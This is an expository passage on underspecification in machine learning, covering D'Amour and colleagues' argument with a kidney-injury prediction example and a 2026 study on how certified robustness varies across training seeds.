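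D'Amour and colleagues write that some aspect of a complex model will almost certainly be underspecified, and that the challenge is to make sure that the application does not depend on that aspect. The function C(x) in the Bradley–Terry model, for example, matters only to a developer who combines reward models. People affected by a model may also disagree about which differences matter. A bank may not care which of two equally accurate models it uses, but the choice matters to an applicant who would get a loan under only one of them.

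The term "underspecification" is therefore most useful when someone states a requirement in advance and shows that a model can meet it without a lower score. If no such model exists, the objective is misspecified for that use. D'Amour and colleagues give a preliminary example from a system that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients. Its models relied to different degrees on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. Training a model without the timestamps removed this dependence and left the held-out score unchanged.

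Keeping the seed that does best on a stress test is a less dependable remedy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a classifier's output can be proven not to change when an image is slightly altered. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on another, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation between scores on the two test sets was as low as 31%. A seed that looked robust on the first Mars set was therefore often unremarkable on the second.
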